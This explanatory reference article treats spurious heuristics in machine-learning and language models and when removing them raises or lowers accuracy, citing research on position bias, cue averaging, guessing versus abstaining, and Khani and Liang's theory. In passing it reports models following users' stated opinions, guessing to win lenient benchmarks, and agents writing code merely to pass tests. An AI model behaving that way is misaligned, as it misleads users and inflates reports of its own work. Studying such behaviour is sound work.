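# When removing a spurious heuristic improves capability and when it degrades it

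## What a spurious heuristic is and how a correction is scored

The examples used to train a machine-learning model usually allow more than one way of getting the answer right. Suppose a developer trains a language model on multiple-choice questions whose writers happened to make A the right answer more often than B, C or D. The model can learn the subject matter, but it can also learn to choose A more often, which lowers its error on the training questions whatever their subject. On an exam whose right answers are spread evenly across the letters, the same tendency causes mistakes.

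A *cue* is a property of the input that a model can use to predict the answer, such as the letter A here, a particular word, or the user's stated opinion. The *core features* are the parts of the input that determine the right answer, here the question and the text of the options. A *spurious heuristic*, or *shortcut*, is a model's reliance on a cue whose link to the right answer held in training but may not hold in use. A *correction* is any change to data, training, weights, prompt or decoding (the step that turns output probabilities into text) meant to reduce that reliance. Saying that a model "prefers" option A means only that it picks A more often than the content of the options warrants.

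Removing a spurious heuristic often improves a model's performance, but it can also reduce it. The Stanford AI Lab described on its blog an experiment in which a small network judged from photographs whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. The network also received a marker for earrings, which are correlated with lipstick in that dataset but don't determine whether someone is wearing it. Removing the marker lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point, from about 82%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both lipstick and earrings or neither, and rose for people who wore only one of the two. This reference identifies the conditions under which correcting a spurious heuristic raises or lowers task performance.

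The multiple-choice example describes a real bias, but current models show much less of it. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) drew 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, with each letter the correct answer to 250 of them. The open model llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options of law-school admission questions changed frontier models' results on only 0.5–6.2% of items. Small models' results changed on 25–30%, though about as often for the better as for the worse. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that position bias is smaller in frontier models but persists when they pick among candidate answers to questions about videos.

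### Why training produces heuristics

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave a single name to such failures, which researchers had described under various names for decades. It defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. In its toy example, a three-layer network had to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between shape and location, because it had learned location. A rule based on shape, or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would have fitted the training images equally well, so nothing in the images or labels favoured the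 rule that people intended.

The same thing happens outside toy cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to tell hospitals apart, partly from a metal token visible on the X-rays, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

Which rule counts as the shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with a dataset of birds photographed against water or land. The background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their anatomy, but it is the relevant cue if the task is to classify them by habitat, in which case the anatomy becomes the distraction. So nobody can list the bad cues without first saying what the model is for. Whether a cue is irrelevant or necessary to an answer will matter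 a good deal when the cue is a word.

Models pick up shortcuts even when they could learn the core features, partly because shortcuts reduce the loss. The loss measures how wrong a model's predictions on the training examples are, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) gives "prefer option A" and "agree with the user" as examples of heuristics that help during training but cause errors afterwards.

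Shortcuts also tend to be easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They built artificial datasets in which a core feature gave the right label 90% of the time, while a shortcut feature gave it less often but appeared in the input at a larger scale. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64-fold relative to the core feature, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and greater depth made it worse.

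When a shortcut and a core feature are correlated, as they were in these datasets, even the optimal classifier relies somewhat on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore count only reliance beyond that amount as bias. A correction that eliminates all reliance on the shortcut may remove useful evidence along with the excess, at least while the test data resemble the training data.

Models might pick up a letter cue by training on questions that models wrote, because those questions place the correct answer unevenly. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that LLaMA models tend to put the correct answer at A, that Gemini models favour B and C, and that nearly all models underuse D. This is probably not the only cause. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among LLaMA models of different sizes trained on the same data, and they suspected an interaction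 between the data, model size and training settings.

### Where a correction can act

A developer can shuffle the options in the data so that right answers fall evenly on all the letters, or change the training objective from average error to error on the kind of example the model handles worst. A researcher can look for the units inside the network that carry the bias toward A and switch them off. Either can also divide the output probability of each letter by an estimate of the model's bias toward that letter, which leaves the weights unchanged.

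*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of methods against social bias, uses a similar classification, but it groups changes to the prompt with changes to the training data and treats rewriting finished text as a separate stage.

### Three kinds of accuracy

*In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data, where the cue still predicts the answer. *Shifted accuracy* is accuracy on test data where the link between cue and answer is weaker, absent or reversed. Matton and colleagues define this shift precisely by having training and test data differ only in how often each value of the cue occurs with each label. The best predictor unaffected by every such change gives the probability of the label given the core features alone. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group of examples where the model does worst, usually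 examples where the cue points to the wrong answer.

The table below uses invented numbers. In the training data, 75% of the right answers are at A; in the shifted test, 25% are.

| Accuracy (%) | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer is A | 96 | 84 |
| Questions whose answer is B, C or D | 60 | 80 |
| In-distribution (75% of answers at A) | 87 | 83 |
| Shifted (25% of answers at A) | 69 | 81 |
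| Worst-group | 60 | 80 |

The correction lowers accuracy by 12 points on questions whose answer is A, where the heuristic had been supplying some right answers that the model would otherwise have missed, and raises it by 20 points on the rest. Each average weights the accuracies on these two groups by their share of the questions. In-distribution accuracy before the correction, for example, is 0.75 × 96 + 0.25 × 60 = 87. The share of A-answers at which the correction leaves average accuracy unchanged lies between the shares in the two mixes and is calculated in the next section.

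If someone corrects a model for the sake of safety, for instance to stop it from agreeing with whatever the user believes, any resulting fall in task performance is a *capability tax* (the older term is "alignment tax") and any rise is a *capability bonus*. If the correction in the table had been made for safety, one evaluator could correctly report a tax of 4 points and another a bonus of 12.

Real results can look much like the invented ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, put photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Standard training gave 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on the worst group. Their correction, group DRO, trains the model to minimise the loss on its worst group. Combined with a strong penalty on large weights,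 it gave 96.6% and 84.6%, so average accuracy fell by less than a point while worst-group accuracy rose by almost 25 points. When they stopped training early instead of using the penalty, the figures were 93.2% and 86.0%, which is slightly better on the worst group but noticeably worse on average.

The sign of the average effect also depends on the baseline. Standard training with the same strong penalty reached only 95.7% on average and 21.3% on the worst group, and group DRO improved both figures. Both comparisons are valid. Comparison with the 97.3% baseline shows what a developer gives up by leaving ordinary practice, while comparison with the 95.7% baseline isolates the effect of the new objective.

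### Score, ability and usefulness

"The correction made the model worse" can mean that its score fell, that it lost an ability, or that it became less useful to its users. These claims need different evidence, but discussions of capability taxes often conflate them.

A model's score can change a lot without any change to the model. Llama-30B's score on MMLU questions rose from 53.1 to 68.2 when Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to option A, and fell to 41.2 when they moved every correct answer to D. More consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate either. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested a method that asks each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and combines the results. Models then changed their answers less often when the options were reordered, but partly because they chose the same wrong option each time.

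Ability is harder to determine. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", so a failed test is only weak evidence that the ability is missing. On this view, an output correction that cancels the lean towards A and yields more right answers improves the model's performance, but arguably not its ability.

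A passed test can mislead in the opposite direction. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, despite their poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. If a correction removes a cue like this and a model's score drops, the lost points were never evidence of the ability being tested.

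Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the thing it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in construct validity in almost all of them. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which makes it hard to tell whether a disputed loss in capability of a point or two is real.

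A model's usefulness can change while its ability stays the same. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with added classifiers that screen prompts on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 scores far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as exploit development, but according to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers divert those requests to the older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The higher score combines two models' answers and the lower one mostly reflects the screening, so neither cleanly measures Fable 5's ability in science. The gap still matters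 to users with no fallback model, who get no answer to the refused questions.

Even a score free of such complications may be a poor measure of usefulness. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four open-source maintainers review 296 code changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automated tests, even after adjusting for how often they rejected human-written changes that their projects had actually accepted. Their acceptance rate for the agents' work was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. METR does not conclude that the agents are incapable of doing better, since they had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting might fix many of the faults. A correction that stopped an agent from writing code merely to satisfy the tests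 could therefore lower its benchmark score while increasing the number of changes maintainers would accept.

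## How the test data and the scoring rule decide the sign

In the invented multiple-choice results above, the correction lowered accuracy by 12 points on questions whose answer was A and raised it by 20 points on the others. If a fraction q of the test questions have the answer A, average accuracy changes by 20(1 − q) − 12q = 20 − 32q points, which is zero when q is 62.5%. The same correction to the model therefore lowers average accuracy on a test with more A-answers than that and raises it on a test with fewer.

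That calculation takes the losses and gains on the two groups as given. To predict them, we need an account of how a trained model weighs a cue against the rest of the input. Matton and colleagues give one and base a correction method on it.

### What a cue adds to a prediction

Their account has a label Y, equal to 1 or 0, some core content, and a cue S. In one of their tasks, the label is whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, the core content is the problem with its solution, and the cue is a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. As before, only the link between cue and label may change at test time. They also assume that the trained model reproduces the true probabilities of its training data, and that the cue and the core content are independent given the label. Among correct solutions, for example, users are no more likely to approve of clear ones than clumsy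 ones.

Bayes' rule then gives the model's odds for label 1 on an input with cue value s:

P(Y=1 | core, s) / P(Y=0 | core, s) = [P(Y=1 | core) / P(Y=0 | core)] × [P(s | Y=1) / P(s | Y=0)]

The last factor can leave out the core content because of the independence assumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, so:

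logit(model) = logit(best cue-invariant predictor) + λ(s), where λ(s) = log [P(s | Y=1) / P(s | Y=0)]

The first term is the evidence from the core content alone. The second term pushes the prediction toward one label by the same amount for every input with that cue value. It is positive if the cue value occurred more often with label 1 than with label 0 in the training data, negative if it occurred less often, and zero if it occurred equally often with both. All the probabilities in λ come from the training data, so the push stays the same when the link between cue and label weakens or reverses in the test data.

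Removing the cue's push changes the model's decision only on inputs where the push opposes the core evidence and outweighs it. The correction therefore raises accuracy if the core evidence is right more often than the cue on those inputs, and lowers it if the cue is right more often.

### A break-even example

Suppose that the two labels are equally common, that the core evidence alone gives the right label 80% of the time, and that the cue agreed with the label 90% of the time in training. The core evidence then gives odds of 4 to 1 and the cue gives odds of 9 to 1. When they conflict, the combined odds are 9 to 4 in favour of the cue, so the model assigns a probability of about 69% to the cue's answer and chooses it. The model also gives the cue's answer when the two agree, so its accuracy equals the rate at which the cue agrees with the label in the test data.

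A corrected model that uses only the core evidence is right 80% of the time on any of these tests. If the cue still agrees with the label 90% of the time, the correction lowers accuracy by 10 points, which doubles the number of mistakes. At 80% agreement, the correction makes no difference on average. At 50%, where the cue is worthless, it raises accuracy by 30 points. If the link reverses and the cue agrees only 10% of the time, the gain is 70 points.

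If the cue instead agrees with the label only 70% of the time in training, it gives odds of 7 to 3. These are weaker than the core evidence's odds of 4 to 1, so the core evidence determines the decision whenever the two conflict. Removing the cue therefore changes no decisions, and accuracy stays at 80% on every test.

Removing the cue does change the model's probabilities. With the cue, the model is 90% confident when cue and content agree and 63% confident when they conflict. Without it, the model is 80% confident in both cases. If the cue agrees with the label 70% of the time in the test data, the first pair of figures is correct and more informative than a uniform 80%. If agreement falls to 50%, 80% is correct throughout, and the model that uses the cue is overconfident when cue and content agree and underconfident when they conflict. Removing the cue therefore has no effect on accuracy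 in either test, but scoring the probabilities would show a loss on the first and a gain on the second.

In real data, the strength of the core evidence varies between inputs, so even a weak cue will flip some decisions where that evidence is weak. Real networks also depart from the assumption that the model has learned the training probabilities exactly. Some rely too much on an easily extracted cue, as Hermann and colleagues' networks did. For these, reducing the cue's influence to the level the training probabilities justify should help even on data like the training data. But removing a cue can also lower accuracy even when the cue adds no information to the core features.

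### Averaging over edited cues

Retraining on data in which the cue and the label are unrelated would make λ zero. Many people who use a language model have neither its weights nor labelled data, so Matton and colleagues propose counterfactual test-time augmentation, which corrects the trained model's predictions instead. A second language model rewrites each test input to produce one version for each possible value of the cue, keeping the rest of the text the same. The trained model makes a prediction for each version, and the method averages them. If the cue is the gender of the person in a biography, there is one version about a man and one about a woman, and the average doesn't depend on which one the user submitted.

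The simplest way to weight the average is uniform weighting, which counts every version equally. In the example with the 90% cue, suppose an input's content alone gives label 1 a probability of 80%. The model gives label 1 a probability of 97% on the version whose cue also points to 1, and 31% on the version whose cue points to 0. The uniform average is 64%, well below the 80% supported by the content.

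Uniform weighting still ranks inputs correctly. The log-odds for each version are the core term plus a constant, by the decomposition, so stronger core evidence raises the predicted probability for every version, and therefore any average of them with fixed weights. This is enough for sorting solutions from most to least likely to be correct, but someone who acts on every probability above 70% would miss the input in the example.

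The weights that give exactly the right probability are the training frequencies of each cue value among inputs with the same core content. Here they are 74% and 26%, which gives 0.74 × 97% + 0.26 × 31% = 80%. A user cannot look up these frequencies without the training data, so the model-weighted version of the method estimates them from the probability the trained model assigns to each version's text. If most paralegals in the training biographies were women, a model that has learned this should assign a higher probability to the female version of a paralegal's biography. The estimate is sound only if the model's text probabilities match the training data and the rewriting does not make one version longer or less fluent than another.

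Both conditions can fail, so Matton and colleagues run three diagnostic tests on unlabelled test data and fall back on uniform weights if any of them fails:

- The first measures how far a change of cue moves the model's log-odds on average. If the largest shift is below 0.5, all weightings give nearly the same result and there is little point in estimating one.
- The second looks for weights that have collapsed onto a single cue value, meaning that the typical input puts more than 80% of its weight there.
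- The third checks that the weight on the cue value associated with label 1 rises as the core evidence for label 1 gets stronger, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

The tests favor uniform weights because bad weights can do more harm than an unnecessary fallback to uniform ones. Under the theory's assumptions, an unnecessary fallback distorts only the probabilities, while bad weights can also spoil the ranking.

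### The same correction on three test sets

Matton and colleagues tried the method on six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In the maths task, the models judged whether a solution was correct, and the cue was the end of the user's message, which called the solution correct, called it incorrect or expressed uncertainty. In the occupation task, they judged whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue was gender. The researchers fine-tuned each model on data that strongly linked the cue to the label. In the occupation data, for instance, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. They then tested each model on the same pool of items with three cue distributions: the same link as in training (matched), no link to the label (balanced), and the reverse of the training link.

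The table gives AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen example of label 1 above a randomly chosen example of label 0. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each score is the mean over the six models after fine-tuning on both the input text and the label. "Corrected" scores use test-time averaging, with weights chosen using the diagnostic tests.

| AUROC | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
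|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, uncorrected | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 |
| Maths, corrected | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Maths, trained on balanced data | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.688 |
| Occupation, uncorrected | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| Occupation, corrected | 0.921 | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| Occupation, trained on balanced data | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

In both tasks, the correction lowers AUROC on the matched test and raises it on the other two. The drop on the matched test is much larger for maths (0.236) than for occupation (0.067). This fits the break-even example, in which the loss is the gap between the cue's reliability and that of the core evidence. The biographies contain fairly good evidence of occupation even without the cue, while these small models can barely tell a correct maths solution from an incorrect one.

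In maths, the uncorrected models relied almost entirely on the cue. On the reversed test, a model that only followed the cue would be right 5% of the time, and the uncorrected models were right 5.9% of the time. The correction raised their accuracy to 59.7%. In the occupation task, the uncorrected models were right 29.2% of the time, so they must have followed the content instead of the cue in a fair number of cases. The correction raised their accuracy to 84.8%.

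One variant of the method sets the cue to a supposedly neutral value instead of averaging, which can reduce accuracy if the value isn't neutral. In the maths data, "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct" sounds neutral, but it accompanied 47.5% of the correct solutions in training and only 2.5% of the incorrect ones. By the decomposition, it pushes the log-odds toward "correct" by log 19, or about 2.9, exactly as much as an endorsement does. Replacing every opinion with this sentence gave an AUROC of 0.700, the same as uniform averaging, but an accuracy of just 51.3% on a test where half the solutions were correct. The push preserved the ranking but probably moved most of the solutions to the same side of the 50% line.

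Methods that only correct a model's overall bias toward one label left the AUROC in maths at 0.062, because they shift every prediction by the same amount, which doesn't change the ranking that AUROC measures.

Whether model weighting or uniform weighting worked better depended on how the models had been fine-tuned. When training covered the input text as well as the label, model weighting did better, with an AUROC on the reversed test of 0.745 against 0.700 in maths and 0.930 against 0.913 in the occupation task. Training on only the label did not train the model's text probabilities to reflect the link between cue and label, and model weighting then did worse, scoring 0.814 in the occupation task against 0.945 for uniform weighting. The diagnostic tests selected uniform weights for all the models trained on only the label, without any information about how they had been trained.

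Matton and colleagues also fine-tuned models on data in which the cue had no link to the label. Correcting these models did not lower AUROC, which went from 0.706 to 0.724 in maths and from 0.949 to 0.950 in the occupation task. They also tested the original models without fine-tuning. In maths, these models already followed the user's opinion so closely that the correction lowered AUROC from 0.948 to 0.609 on matched data and raised it from 0.113 to 0.609 on reversed data. In the occupation task, they relied on gender much less, so the correction lowered AUROC by only 0.022 on matched data and raised it by only 0.030 on reversed data.

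The method requires a known cue with a known list of values. The researchers also constructed the reversed test to be as unfavourable to the cue as the training data were favourable. Few real deployments are likely to be that extreme, so the balanced column is probably a better guide to the typical benefit. The method can also do worse than retraining. For maths models fine-tuned only on the label, the test-time correction gave 0.676 on the reversed test, compared with 0.791 for training on balanced data.

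### When guessing pays

Changing the scoring rule can also reverse the sign, even on the same questions. Guessing is the simplest example. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. No particular cue triggers this habit, but like a spurious heuristic, it raises scores in training and testing and can do damage in use. Correcting it makes the model say "I don't know" more often.

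Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose c points, and "I don't know" earn 0. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) points on average by giving it. This is more than zero when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 1, then, answering pays above 50% confidence, with a penalty of 3 above 75%, and with a penalty of 9 above 90%. Conversely, an examiner who wants answers only above a confidence of t should set the penalty at t / (1 − t). (Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula yields 3.)

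If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero. Any guess that might be right then has a higher expected score than abstaining, and a correction that stops a model from guessing can only lower its score. Most benchmarks are scored this way. Of the ten popular ones Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They argue that this is a major reason models still guess after the later stages of training, since developers tune models to do well on such benchmarks.

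A companion post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The newer model's accuracy is 2 percentage points lower. But if each right answer adds 1 point and each error subtracts 1, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4. Per 100 questions, the older model gives 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about 4% of the credit for a right answer.

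This comparison shows that a model that knows few of the answers can guess often and gain little accuracy. It does not cleanly measure how much accuracy is lost by abstaining, because the two models differ in more than their willingness to guess.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong quiz answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that a penalty matched to real harm would vary by problem, application and user, and they propose stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. Without a stated threshold, a model that guesses often will win under lenient scoring and a cautious one under strict scoring, so neither is best overall. If the instructions state the threshold, a model that judges its own reliability well can adjust, and the same model can be best at every threshold. The researchers also want the main benchmarks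 to use this scoring, because they think separate hallucination tests do too little to offset the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

### Accuracy and guessing in the models of autumn 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the current version of a factual knowledge test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It covers fields such as law, health and software engineering and reports three measures. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have abstained, so a model with a high rate may still make few errors in total if it knows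 most of the answers.

Which model leads depends on the measure. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had an accuracy of 58% and the highest net score, 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). These figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and Carbon about 4%, so Fable's accuracy was 10 points higher and its error rate about 18 points higher. The two models would tie on these questions if the penalty for a wrong answer were a little over half the credit for a right one, and Carbon would lead if the penalty were larger.

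On an earlier version of the test, a penalty of 1 was almost exactly the break-even point for another pair of models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Argon, and 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their net scores were 42 and 43, despite the 13-point difference in accuracy.

Frontier developers handle this trade-off differently. In October 2026, hallucination rates on the current version of the test were 4% for Argon, 11% for Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2. In the firm's overall index, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according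 to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Comparisons between successive models do not show how much accuracy a model loses by guessing less, because knowledge changes at the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. A model with more knowledge can abstain more often when it lacks the answer and still answer more questions correctly, so GPT-6 Astra might have scored even higher on accuracy if it had kept guessing at the old rate.

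## Why deleting a redundant cue can lower accuracy

In the break-even example, removing the cue could lower accuracy because the cue carried information that the core evidence lacked. Removing a cue can lower accuracy even when the cue is redundant, meaning that the core features already determine both the cue and the right answer. Khani and Liang (2020) proved this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* and, for a simple class of models, worked out exactly when it happens.

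Earlier research had identified two other reasons why removing a cue can lower accuracy. First, the core features may be weak. If a photograph is too blurred to show an object clearly, the background helps to identify it, and even the best possible model would use the background. Sharper images would help with this problem. Second, the removal may damage other features. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab post, a model names the sport in a photograph, and removing information about the athlete's gender also corrupts the image of the weights and the bar. More careful removal would help here. Khani and Liang added a third cause, scarce training data, which more varied data would address.

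### A preference for small weights

Khani and Liang studied linear regression without noise. Each input has a vector z of d core features. The target is y = θ*ᵀz and the cue is s = β*ᵀz, where θ* and β* are fixed vectors of true weights. The *full model* receives z and s, and the *core model* receives only z. Because there are fewer training examples than features, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and each model uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent provably reaches this solution for linear regression, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, but the result is only suggestive for deep networks.

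Suppose there are two core features, with θ* = [2, 2] and β* = [1, α]. The only training example, z = [1, 0], has s = 1 and y = 2 and contains no information about the second feature.

The core model learns the weights [2, 0], whose squares sum to 4. The full model can fit the same example with squared weights that sum to only 2, by putting a weight of 1 on the first feature and 1 on the cue. Since s = z₁ + αz₂, its prediction is then z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂, the same as that of a core model with weights [2, α].

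The true weight on the second feature is 2. The core model's weight is off by 2 and the full model's by |α − 2|, so deleting the cue raises the error exactly when 0 < α < 4, provided the second feature varies in the test data. At α = 2, the full model is perfect after a single training example. At α = −2, its weight is off by 4, compared with 2 for the core model. In effect, the cue provides an estimate of the weight on a feature that the training data left out, and deleting the cue sets that estimate to zero.

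Deleting the same cue can help some groups and harm others. With θ* = [2, 2, 2], β* = [1, 2, −2] and the single training example [1, 0, 0], the full model's effective weights are [2, 2, −2] and the core model's are [2, 0, 0]. Deletion hurts a group whose members differ mainly in the second feature and helps one whose members differ mainly in the third. (Khani and Liang's text swaps these two features, but the weights give the result stated here.) If the two features are uncorrelated, deletion raises average error when the second has more than three times the variance of the third.

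### The general condition

Let Π be the matrix that projects onto the directions the training inputs cover, so that I − Π keeps only what they leave out. Let Σ = E[zzᵀ] describe the test inputs. The full model gives the cue the weight

ŵ = β*ᵀΠθ* / (1 + β*ᵀΠβ*)

Both models are exactly right in the covered directions, so only the remaining directions contribute to the error. Define

c = β*ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ* and v = β*ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β*

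The full model's mean squared error minus the core model's is then ŵ²v − 2ŵc. This gives Khani and Liang's Proposition 1: deleting the cue raises the error if and only if

ŵ and c have the same sign, and |ŵ| < 2|c| / v.

The sign of ŵ shows whether the cue and the target move together in the directions the training data cover, and the sign of c shows whether they do so in the directions found only in the test data. Test error is lowest when the cue's weight is c/v, so the full model has lower test error than the model without the cue whenever ŵ lies between 0 and 2c/v. In the two-feature example, ŵ = 1, c = 2α and v = α² (if the second feature has variance 1), which again gives 0 < α < 4.

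Deleting a cue can lower accuracy even when the cue and the target depend on entirely different features. Suppose the target equals the first of three features, the cue copies the second, and the only training example is [1, 1, 1]. The core model puts 1/3 on each feature. The full model puts 1/4 on each feature and 1/4 on the cue, so it behaves like [1/4, 1/2, 1/4]. On the test input [1, 1, 0], whose target is 1, the full model predicts 3/4 and the core model 2/3, so deletion hurts. On [1, 0, 0], whose target is also 1, they predict 1/4 and 1/3, so deletion helps. The cue gets its weight because the first two features occurred together in training. More generally, Khani and Liang prove that with at least four features and almost any target weights θ* and cue weights β*, there are a training set and two test sets on which deletion has opposite effects. The exception is a cue that is a multiple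 of the target, because deleting it never helps.

Even when the data are balanced so that the cue is statistically independent of the target, removing the cue can raise or lower accuracy. In one of Khani and Liang's examples, the target's true weights on the features are θ* = [1, 0, 1, 0] and the cue's are β* = [1, 1, −1, −1]. The cue equals 1 in every training and test example, so it carries no information about the target. The training inputs [1, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0, 0] have targets 1 and 0. The full model still puts a weight of 1/3 on the cue, because doing so reduces the overall size of its other weights. On the test inputs [0, 2, 1, 0] and [0, 2, 0, 1], removing the cue lowers the sum of squared errors from 17/9 to 1. On [0, 0, 1, −2] and [−1, 1, 1, −2], which have the same cue values and targets, removing it raises the sum from 8/9 to 2.

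So counting how often each cue value occurs with each label is not enough to tell whether deleting the cue will help. But the theorem describes the worst case. Balanced training data worked well in Matton and colleagues' maths and occupation tasks, and the theorem doesn't imply that such successes are rare.

### Three experiments with few labels

Khani and Liang then tested small models on real data, averaging results over 50 runs. In Double-MNIST, the model must name the left of two handwritten digits shown side by side. The cue is the label of the right digit, which matches the left one 90% of the time. The CelebA task is the earlier lipstick experiment, with earrings as the cue. For each of these two tasks, they trained a two-layer network on 1,000 labelled examples. For the third task, they trained a logistic regression model on 500 labelled Wikipedia comments to detect toxic ones. The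 cue was any of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Chinese". For the core model, they replaced these terms with a placeholder.

| Accuracy (%) | Share of data | Full model | Core model | Self-trained model without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 100 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Same digits | 90 | 96.6 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Different digits | 10 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 56.7 |
| CelebA, all | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
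| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Toxic comments, all | 100 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

Deletion lowered overall accuracy in all three tasks. The gain of almost 26 points for people wearing only earrings hardly affects the average, because they appear in just 3.4% of the photographs. In the toxicity task, deletion made accuracy more similar across identity terms. The largest gap between terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points in the share of toxic comments caught, and from 20.5 to 1.8 points in the share of harmless comments passed. For comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on the toxic ones and rose by 19 points on the harmless ones.

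The experiments agree with the theorem but do not isolate its mechanism. On Double-MNIST, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew, as expected if scarce data cause the loss. But a small network trained with 1,000 labels also extracts the core features imperfectly, so a cue that is still reliable in the test data can supply label information the network failed to extract. In the toxicity data, Khani and Liang found comments that were toxic about some groups and not others, and biased labels, such as a "toxic" label on "username is gay". In these cases, the identity term carries information about the label that the rest of the comment lacks.

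Khani and Liang also measured *robust accuracy*, which counts an answer as right only if it stays right for every possible value of the cue. The full models scored 47.3% on Double-MNIST, 66.7% on CelebA and 74.9% on toxic comments. A core model ignores the cue, so its robust accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. Deleting the cue therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point in each task and raised robust accuracy by between 14 and 45 points. They prove that in the linear setting, with bounded inputs, the full model always has lower robust accuracy than the core model.

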